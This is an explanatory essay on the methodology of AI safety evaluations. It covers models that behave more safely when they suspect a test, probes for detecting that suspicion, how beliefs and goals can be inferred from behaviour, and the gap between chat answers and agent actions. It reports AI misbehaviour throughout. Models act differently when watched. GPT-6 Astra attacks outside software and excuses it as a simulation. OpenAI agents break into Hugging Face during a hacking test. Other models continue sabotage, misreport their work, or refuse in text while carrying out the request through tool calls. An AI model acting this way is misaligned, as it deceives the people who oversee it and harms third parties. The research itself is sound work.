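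Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom concluded that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their safety scores. On safety benchmarks, models mentioned a test in roughly 3% to 6% of runs, and in those runs they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The affected models included Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Refusals fell when Aranguri and Bloom edited the models' chains of thought.

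Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations work before testing them. The models then scored as safer, even where their reasoning didn't mention a test.

The first and last of these results are consistent with each other. If a model can recognise a test and act on that without saying so, deleting its statements about being tested should change little, and teaching it about tests could change its behaviour without leading it to mention them. But the training may have had its effect in another way. Documents that explain what safety tests look for also explain what counts as safe, and a model could learn that without becoming more suspicious.

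Stated awareness also makes little difference to the overall refusal rate. Even at the top of both ranges, where 6% of runs mention a test and those runs refuse 18 points more often, the overall rate rises by only about one point. Part of the difference between runs that mention a test and runs that don't can also come from the requests themselves, since a crudely harmful request looks like a test and would lead to refusals anyway. Comparing runs of the same request avoids this problem.

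Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the possible routes inside one model, QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons, the network's individual computing units, whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed the activity of these neurons at its usual level in the other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B and in three versions of another model cut the share of runs that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, from a starting range of 12.6% to 51.8%.

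Refusals fell too, but mostly not because QwQ-32B had stopped mentioning tests. On questions where it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 selected neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Some of the selected neurons apparently contribute to refusal directly. When the researchers left that contribution intact, about half of the lost refusals came back. They attribute 4% to 10% of the whole decrease to the model no longer mentioning a test, with a margin of error that includes zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the share due to unstated awareness of being tested, since other internal changes may account for some of it.

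This is consistent with Knecht and colleagues' conclusion that the words themselves have little effect. However, there are no such words to remove from a run in which the model would never have mentioned a test, so the 4% to 10% depends on how many runs would otherwise mention one.

Averages may also hide larger effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes two kinds of test awareness, the thought that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions and the thought that the user is testing its boundaries. In that study, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it had the first thought than when it had the second. An experiment that inserted sentences expressing both thoughts could show no average effect even if each kind of sentence had a strong one.

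These points leave one disagreement unresolved. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about covert behaviour, reported that removing awareness made harmful covert acts more common and adding it made them less common. Awareness may matter more for these acts because an agent acting covertly has to consider who might be watching, whereas refusing a harmful question takes one decision. The evidence that words have little effect comes from open-weight models, and it would be rash to extend it to a frontier agent that could hide the fact that it had deleted a folder.

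### When suspicion may make behaviour worse

Models seemed to behave better in the blackmail scenario when they suspected a test, but suspicion may have made GPT-6 Astra behave worse. Souly and colleagues gave Astra and two earlier OpenAI models hacking challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Other language models simulated everything outside the agent, and OpenAI's classifiers for blocking such attacks were off.

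Compared with the other models' reasoning, Astra's more often suggested that its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a justification for attacking. If the justification was sincere, the mixture formula can lower the estimate for real targets. Suppose Astra took 60% of runs for simulations and attacked in 40% of those. The observed attack rate of 29% across all runs would then mean that it attacked in only 12.5% of the others.

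But a stated justification may be an excuse. Astra once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake, saying it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have driven some of the attacks and may explain part of the increase over earlier models, but they don't claim to know how much. They add that the attacks broke the rules of the challenge whether or not the targets existed.

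The same problem affected an earlier version of the evaluation, which supplied results for Astra's system card. For the later version, the researchers gave the simulating model tools for details such as file fingerprints, and told it to go back and correct its mistakes when Astra noticed them. These changes improve the simulation, but the simulating model can't correct a mistake that Astra notices and doesn't mention.

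### What each method can miss

The usual way to tell whether a model takes a scenario for a test is to read its chain of thought. Developers report rates of test awareness measured this way in system cards, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such rates as a lower bound, because a model may be aware of a test and not write it down. A reader can also miss remarks that the model does write down. Astra's reasoning was unlike that of earlier models, and the automated tools used by Souly and colleagues sometimes overlooked its remarks about simulation when they read a whole transcript at once. A model's reasoning may also not match its actions. When UK AISI had models continue from a history that contained sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and actions disagreed in 65% of the cases where it continued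 the sabotage.

Aranguri has proposed measuring how likely a model is to mention a test at a given point, instead of waiting for it to do so. This detects remarks that the model might have made but by chance didn't, though it misses any awareness of the test that the model would never express.

Telling the model that the situation is real may not convince it. *VirtualCrime* (2026) told models that a user was carrying out their plans in the real world. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models almost never rated the claim as credible, while GPT-4.1 accepted the most persuasive version in 87.2% of runs. Such claims can change a model's behavior even when it doesn't believe them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs when the prompt made no such claims and in 73.2% when it made claims about both reality and responsibility. An evaluator who saw only the change in refusals could easily conclude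 that the model had believed the claims.

Researchers can look for awareness of being tested with a probe, a simple statistical rule that scores the model's internal activity on a prompt as more test-like or more like ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built probes for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). At the best layer of each model, the probe scored a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' answers almost never expressed this awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether they would.

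The probe may have detected that the models recognized the tests even when their output didn't mention it. But the test prompts came from a benchmark about honesty and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so they also differ in style and subject. A probe can separate them by those differences alone, so its success doesn't show that the models concluded they were being tested.

Researchers can also steer a model by changing the internal activity that a probe reads. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was in a test, the model took misaligned actions more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The results for QwQ-32B show why such changes are hard to interpret. If steering lowers refusals by ten points, and half of that drop occurs because steering directly damages refusal, the model's view of the situation can account for at most five points.

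Other evaluators try to make tests more realistic and have people or models rate the realism. A high rating shows that the scenario looks real to the rater, but the system under test may notice different things. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

Making an audit more realistic also changes what the model has the opportunity to do, as well as how much it suspects a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared basic automated audits with more realistic ones. The number of transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.8 clearly misreported its work or showed related faults rose from 5 in the basic audits to 14 in the realistic ones. But the basic audits were too short and offered too few tools for this behaviour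 to occur. The longer tasks gave the model something to misreport, so the rise is weak evidence that it had stopped suspecting a test.

### Models built to hide their awareness

Researchers can properly check any of these methods only with cases where they know whether the model recognised the test. Some therefore train models to reveal this with a secret sign.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add a certain kind of annotation to computer code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The annotations were still more common in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65.3 points in a smaller one, so awareness of the test still affected the models' behavior when their reasoning didn't mention it.

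Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, 94.3% when the model was told it was being evaluated, and none when it was told it was not. Telling the model it was deployed had much less effect than telling it that it was not being evaluated, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

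The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared. They used three families of methods, including probes, and measured how often each ranked a case with the symbol above one without it. Across four benchmarks, the median score of the best method in each family was between 63% and 72%, and all three scored close to chance on at least one benchmark. This was supposed to be an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions.

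The model is less useful for checking tests of agents. In simulated office scenarios based on *Agentic Misalignment*, it produced the symbol in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt said it was being evaluated. Its training prompts were in the style of benchmark questions, which look very different from work with tools, and its use of the symbol didn't carry over.

### How an added detail can work through suspicion

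Whether the system thinks it is being tested depends on the scenario, so adding details can change its behaviour by making the scenario look more or less like a test. Even the wording of the system prompt can matter. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness disappeared when the researchers removed instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking.

Suppose the folder agent deletes in 1% of the runs it believes are tests and 41% of the others, and nothing written in the scenario changes either rate. Two enrichments could still give very different results if one made the agent believe it was being tested more often than the other did.

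| Version of the scenario | Taken as a test | Runs ending in deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90% | 5% |
| Two weeks of ordinary office email added | 60% | 17% |
| A warning that a court needs the folder tomorrow and no copy exists | 97% | 2.2% |

The email made the firm more believable, and the warning was so dramatic that the agent almost always suspected a test. An evaluator would probably report, wrongly, that a full inbox makes the agent careless and that it takes care of irreplaceable files. A good control for the warning would be an equally dramatic one about something unrelated to the folder, such as a court hearing over the firm's lease. If that lowers the deletion rate just as much, the missing copy is unlikely to be the reason the agent deletes less often. A neutral sentence of the same length wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would be less dramatic.

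The evaluator can also vary the model's suspicion more directly, by running the same office scenario with the folder's parent directory named "projects" in half of the runs and "test_env" in the other half. Separate copies of the model can estimate how likely the firm is to exist in each version. If the copies are much more suspicious of the "test_env" version but the deletion rate stays the same over many runs, suspicion probably matters little to this decision, and the 5% needs less correction. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the evaluator has good reason to think the original 5% was already too low, but can't tell from the size of the fall by how much.

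## Beliefs, goals and intentions behind the behaviour

An evaluator can run only some of the enrichments a claim has to cover, and users will eventually put the agent into situations nobody tested. Knowing the agent's beliefs and goals would help predict what it does in them. If the agent believes the drive has a backup and wants to avoid losing the firm's work, we can expect it to leave the old project folder alone on a drive with no backup, even if nobody has tested that version. Some behaviours that evaluators look for can't be defined without referring to internal states. For example, an agent that tells a customer something false has deceived the customer only if it knew the statement was false.

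### One deletion, two explanations

Suppose the agent deletes the folder without saying why. It may have cared about the data and believed there was a backup, or it may have believed there was no backup and not cared.

A simple illustrative model shows why we can't infer from the deletion alone whether the agent thought a backup was likely or cared little about losing the folder. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to a backup existing, and let L be how bad it would find the permanent loss of the folder, in units where freeing the space is worth 1. An agent that weighs consequences will delete the folder when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is less than 1.

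| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to a backup (p) | 99% | 10% |
| How bad it finds a permanent loss (L) | 50 | 0.5 |
| Original text: expected loss | 0.5, deletes | 0.45, deletes |
| Convinced that a backup exists | 0, deletes | 0, deletes |
| Convinced that no other copy exists | 50, leaves it alone | 0.5, deletes |

The two agents behave identically on the original text and on the version that adds a nightly backup. They differ only in the version where no other copy exists. An evaluator who tested only the backup version could not tell which agent this was, however many times they ran it.

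In general, a deletion shows only that (1 − p)L is less than 1, which puts almost no limit on L if p is unknown. If the evaluator could establish that the agent gave a backup a probability p of 90%, the deletion would show that L was below 10.

A third kind of agent has simply learned to delete the largest old folder whenever a disk is full, without weighing any considerations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. A similar test for the folder agent would have the employee mention that a new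 disk has arrived and nobody needs the space any more. The careless agent would then have no reason to delete the folder, but an agent with the habit might delete it anyway.

### Why the usual clues are missing

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind study deception detectors, tools meant to flag when an AI system is strategically deceiving someone. To test such a tool, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples, because the label depends on what the model believed and wanted.

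Smith and colleagues give an example from an early version of a published dataset. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with only one letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter. This would count as a lie told to stop an attack if only the letter were scored. But the model frequently then told the user that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan, which a competent liar would not do. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was trying both to refuse and to follow the one-letter instruction. They also say it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to leave out its usual disclaimer.

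We usually resolve this kind of ambiguity in people and animals by treating one of the unknowns as known. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can make a reasonable guess at the third. Biologists can be fairly confident about what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for a language model, and researchers disagree about whether it has any. Training reduces a model's error, but reducing error may not be something the model wants, just as maximising genetic fitness may not be something a dog wants, even though evolution selected for it.

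Beliefs are harder to determine too, because a prompt can change them. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. When prompts instead cast Gemini as a character in a dramatic story, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again after being told "You can stop roleplaying now". So an agent that keeps deleting after reading "There is no other copy of this folder" may be careless, or it may never have believed the sentence. A sentence in a prompt can't guarantee that the agent is "convinced", the word used in the last row of the table.

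Another missing clue is the contrast between what somebody says and what they do, which gives the most convincing evidence of lying. A model that only chats can contradict itself, but that leaves us with two statements and no obvious reason to treat either as the real belief. This part of the critique applies less to agents, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. If the folder agent writes that a backup surely exists and then copies the folder to another drive before deleting it, the copying is good evidence that it had doubts. But agents also work in messier settings, where their behaviour has more possible explanations.

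It is also unclear how far a model's statement commits it to a belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it sounds absurd because asserting something normally conveys that you believe it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on such sentences, and the models largely recognised the absurdity. With reasoning switched on, they accepted such a sentence 53 percentage points more often when the imaginary speaker was reading part of it from a worksheet. But their judgements about what a speaker must believe didn't match what they said they would assert in the speaker's position, and their reasoning tended to recall a rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They didn't test whether the models believe what they assert,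 so the findings are only a reason for caution about taking "there is a backup" as a report of belief.

### The beliefs and goals that predict best

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the real belief behind the behaviour. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it makes good sense of what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981 that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave a version for language models, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

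Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on the interpretationist view, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent. Other philosophers hold that a belief needs some structure inside the system that represents its content. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. For an interpretationist, finding a representation of the backup inside the model would be helpful evidence, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the agent had no belief about the backup.

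The view is most convincing for agents that do many things over a long time. In the simulated town of Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. According to *AI Wellbeing*, little besides this goal would unify that day's conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape. However, the researchers had written the goal themselves, so they already knew what to look for. An evaluator who suspects a goal that nobody wrote down has to distinguish it from all the other goals that fit the same actions.

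Interpretationism doesn't refute the critique by Smith and colleagues, who take much the same view of belief. They hold that a system has a belief insofar as attributing that belief to it helps us predict what it does. They object that researchers often have too little behaviour to choose between the beliefs a system might have. Interpretationism adds an account of which behaviour counts as evidence. Beliefs have to predict what the system would do in other situations, so the folder agent's deletion when given the original text is a small part of the evidence about it, and what it would do on a drive with no other copy is another part. If two descriptions of the agent gave the same predictions in every possible case, an interpretationist would say there was nothing left to find out.

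The definition doesn't specify how good "sufficiently well" has to be. It also assumes a rational system, although language models can give contradictory answers when a question is framed differently. People do that too, and we still credit them with beliefs, so we need some way to measure how consistent a system is.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose such a measure. If a model has a degree of belief about a yes-or-no question, one number should be enough to predict its answers to many different prompts about that question. They call this number z. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher z means the model treats "yes" as more likely.

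They chose three domains and collected 500 cases in each:

- In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In the game domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them has the hidden role of werewolf. The question is whether a particular player has it.
- In the scientific domain, it reads the materials of a survey experiment, and the question is whether one condition produced a higher average than the other.

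For every case, each of nine models answered 16 separate prompts. Three ask how likely "yes" is, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely, and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these just asks what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also state the terms of the decision in one of three ways, at four levels each. At one level, the first version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third states that missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who maximises the expected result should switch from no to yes at the same degree of belief in all three.

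The link between belief and decision is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

where a = 1 means deciding on the action that suits a "yes", and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each decision prompt has its own α and β. Together they set the point at which the model is equally likely to decide either way, which is the z whose logit is −α/β, and β sets how sharply it switches there. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, the switching point is 25%. A model that gives the disease a probability of 10% would recommend screening 10% of the time, and a model that gives it 50% would do so 90% of the time. If β were 10 and the switching point stayed the same, a move from 20% to 30% would be enough to raise the screening rate from about 5% to about 92%.

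Smolin and Wilder deliberately restrict the formula, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. They also assume that z accounts for everything the 16 answers have in common, and they fix its scale by setting z equal to the average of the model's stated probabilities.

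They estimated α and β on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they worked out z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they worked out z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Replacing z with two numbers, or allowing a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

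A sceptic can reply that this shows very little. Some patients look much sicker than others, and any score for how sick a profile looks would put the decisions in roughly the right order without anybody mentioning belief. The stronger evidence comes from prompts of a kind that the fitting had left out. For these, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all three ways of stating the terms:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

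Here τ is the switching point that the prompt implies, such as 20%. They could then fit the formula to decisions framed as thresholds and costs and use it to predict those framed as bets, or fit it to decisions about kidney disease and Werewolf and use it to predict those about experiments. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. A score for how sick a patient looks wouldn't transfer to a bet about a survey. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly less accurate.

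The fitted switching points show that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent screening decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the paper compares here, came closest to switching where the prompt implied it should, and framing had little effect on it. So a model that says 60% and then refuses a favourable bet may still have a consistent belief but convert it into bets in an unexpected way.

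Evaluators may not need 16 prompts, because in the best models the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### What the sixteen prompts leave open

These results justify saying that a capable model gives a particular patient about a 30% chance of having kidney disease, and using that to predict what it will recommend. In every case, though, the prompt included the question, whereas nobody asks the agent about a backup in the folder scenario. An evaluator could ask a copy of the agent and get a stable answer, but the agent may form that belief only when someone raises the subject.

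The method also reveals little about a model's goals, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt supplied one, as a threshold, payoff or cost that a model following instructions would act on. Fixing the goal let Smolin and Wilder infer another part of the triad. In the architecture firm, the agent isn't told how to weigh the drawings against free space.

An evaluator could try to extend the method by writing 500 versions of the office with varying clues about a backup, such as a log from last night, a lapsed invoice from a backup company or an old email about a failed drive. Copies of the agent would estimate the probability of a backup in each version, and the measured runs would show whether the agent deletes the folder. If it starts deleting at a probability of 95%, the earlier formula implies that it finds losing the folder about 20 times as bad as failing to free the space,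 since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If it starts at 30%, the figure is only about 1.4. This would measure the trade-off the agent makes, if agents weigh consequences in this way. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and left longer tasks to future research.

Even a precise description of the agent's trade-off wouldn't explain why it makes it. The agent might spare the folder because losing the drawings would hurt the firm, because it expects a complaint, or because its training rewarded caution with old files. How it would treat a folder whose loss nobody would notice depends on which of these motives it has.

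A concealed aim is even harder to identify. Imagine an agent that wants the folder gone and hides this by acting like a colleague who is sure there is a backup. It says 95% when asked, accepts every bet at good odds and deletes the folder. Its answers fit one value of z perfectly, because a good pretence has to be consistent. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that asking a model the same thing in several ways is often enough to establish what it believes, but not if it is keeping up a lie. The evaluator would need a case in which keeping up the pretence could work against the agent's aim, such as a bet on the backup that would leave the folder in place for good if the agent lost.

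### Beliefs that form during the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular run of it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then sampled five estimates of the probability from the end of each piece. If reasoning only put a fixed belief into words, the five groups of estimates would look alike.

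Runs of the same model tend to share only some of their beliefs. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had followed. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision generally predicted it better, sometimes by a large margin.

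This complicates the advice to question a separate copy of the agent that has read the same text but hasn't acted, because that copy can reason its way to a different belief from the one behind the measured run. An evaluator who can save the run's state would do better to copy it, including all the reasoning so far, just before the agent deletes the folder, and question that copy. The experiment tested two models and no agents, so it is too early to say how much this matters in a long session.

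### When there may be no settled state

The agent may also have had no particular belief to find. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions such as whether the object is bigger than a hand or alive, then gives up and asks for the answer. If we regenerate the chatbot's last reply several times, it may name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. A person playing honestly has an object in mind from the start, but the chatbot may not have settled on one, so there may be no hidden object for better questions to uncover.

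If a model writes "I'll choose a teapot" in reasoning it can still read later, its choice is settled. Whether a state is settled can therefore depend on the scaffold and on what the model has written so far.

The same kind of replay could be used on the folder agent. Suppose we copy a run just after the deletion and ask 100 copies for the probability that a backup existed. If nearly all of them say about 80%, the run probably already contained a fairly definite degree of belief. If half say 95% and half say 5%, the run so far was compatible with both, and the average of 50% describes neither half. Asking more copies would give a more precise estimate of the belief in the first case, but would only measure the split more precisely in the second. The test isn't conclusive, because the copies may invent an answer when asked for one, and their replies may not reflect whatever influenced the agent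 when it deleted the folder.

Human beliefs also have some of this looseness. Smith and colleagues imagine somebody who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, even though the belief that it is at home is definite. An agent could similarly treat the folder as old material that nobody will miss without having any view on whether the firm keeps its copies on tape or on a server, but it will still give an answer if an evaluator asks about the tapes.

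People writing incident reports often want to know what a system really intended. The claim that the agent intended to destroy the firm's only copy means that it believed the folder was the only copy and deleted it with that result in mind. If it was never settled during the run whether there was another copy, that claim is false, and so is the more reassuring claim that the agent intended to remove a duplicate. Some of the dispute over shutdown resistance may have the same problem, if the models had no settled view of what the user wanted. Even if the question about intention has no answer, the evaluator can still find out whether the agent would have deleted the folder after reading that no other copy existed, which is more useful for the firm to know.

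### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Evaluators have more evidence when an agent writes down why it is doing something. Smith and colleagues accept that a transcript in which a model plainly states its intention to deceive is usually easy to label, and they consider such labels sound for current models. But they object to treating the written reasoning as complete, because anyone who relies on it alone will count every unstated deception as honest. The reasoning is still worth taking seriously, partly because the branching experiment found that the beliefs models reported depended heavily on the reasoning that came before.

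In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research tried to infer the motive from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. One reason they give is that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

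Wijk and colleagues say they are "less confident" in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI assistants, whose errors they sometimes didn't notice for a while. These assistants were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers worry that the resulting picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, and they can't rule out that the assistants misled them on purpose.

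Giving the agents the scorer's code could have distinguished the two motives. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should then have lost interest in Hugging Face, while agents that wanted the answers should have carried on. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack.

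## From test scenarios to real use

A claim about an agent can hold in every enriched scenario an evaluator runs and still fail once the architecture firm installs the agent. The firm may put the same model into a different scaffold, and its drive, staff and deadlines will differ from those in the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young name two assumptions an evaluator makes when applying test results to real use. Scaffold-generalisation is the assumption that a model's responses to described scenarios carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it works inside a scaffold. Situation-generalisation is the assumption that its behaviour carries over from the tested situations to other relevant ones.

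Testing more enrichments helps only with situation-generalisation. If the model gives the same answer to every enrichment, each posed as a one-paragraph question, the answer is robust, but nobody has yet seen the agent act. Situation-generalisation is also hard. A few test drives can show that a car is safe, because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we can't assume this of an agent, because its behaviour is far more complex and a few serious lapses could make it unsafe.

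### A paragraph and a feed

Their earlier example of a model about to be replaced shows how much a model has to infer without a short description. The description states that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow, that it can write and run code, and that it could secretly copy itself. In the agent's raw input, a cheerful email announces a new version of "BigTransforma" and doesn't mention retirement, and a file browser shows a folder with instructions for updating models. Nothing in this input states that the agent is BigTransforma or that it could copy anything.

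An agent differs from a model answering a question in its outputs, interaction and internal processing, as well as its inputs. A model that answers a question usually picks one of a few options, whereas an agent acts through small commands that may each look harmless. The folder agent might never consider whether to delete the old project folder, because it writes a script that removes everything nobody has opened for three years. An agent also sees the result of each command and adjusts, so an early mistake can affect the next fifty steps. Its scaffold prompts it to plan and supplies stored notes, so it may reason in ways that a single question would never prompt.

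Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about capability. On one set of questions about dates, a model with tools answered 27.3% correctly, while comparable models without them managed at most 3.9%. The gap shows that scaffolds change what a system can do, but it is weak evidence about what the system is inclined to do. Two other findings are more relevant to inclination. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

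Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that scaffold-generalisation is still an open empirical question. They also concede that short questionnaires may be valid for risks confined to chat, where the model's answer is the behaviour of interest.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A model's answer about the folder might match what it later does for either of two reasons. The description might put the model into the same internal state as the real office would. But differently worded descriptions of the same office can produce different answers, which is evidence against this. Or the model might predict what it would do. Some models do predict their own answers better than other models can, after training on those answers. But predicting a long session in an unfamiliar scaffold is much harder, and models get little training in it.

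Underspecification makes the prediction even harder. Many offices fit the sentence "The drive is nearly full", so even a model that could perfectly predict its behavior in any fully described office would have to consider a representative sample of them and answer with a probability. In the earlier table, the rate of deletion without asking averaged 19.25% with equal weights, but it was 60% when there was a backup and the owner was unreachable. If a model with those rates answers "No, I would ask first", its answer is right for most runs overall but wrong for most runs in that one case. Such a prediction most easily misses the rare situations that matter most for safety.

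### Answers compared with actions

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In the first, the model read an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the second, it received the scenario as a task, with 15 simulated tools and an easy way to ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

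The tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so several things changed at once. The question "permanently delete this file, yes or no?" gives a model a reason to pause that may never come up while it is clearing out a folder. Some models may also have chosen a milder action that needed no permission. Inability to follow rules is an unlikely explanation, because the three models Pochampally tested on explicit written rules about when to ask applied them almost perfectly.

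Every model still tended to use the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it more often judged that it should act, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. Across models, however, those that more often judged that they should act were, if anything, slightly less likely to use the tool, and even that pattern nearly disappeared without the two Gemini models. If the folder agent behaves similarly, short questions could help an evaluator guess which enrichments make it most likely to delete, but not whether it deletes more often than a competitor's agent.

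What a model says about a harmful request and what it does can differ widely. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, all now old, on matched requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Among the requests each model had refused in chat, Command R 7B made a forbidden tool call for 9.8% when tools were available, and Qwen3-14B did so for 51.9%. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

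The wording of the requests changed too, since the versions with tools named the tools to use. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through tool calls in the same response. Under system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained, and an evaluator who read only the text would have recorded them as refusals.

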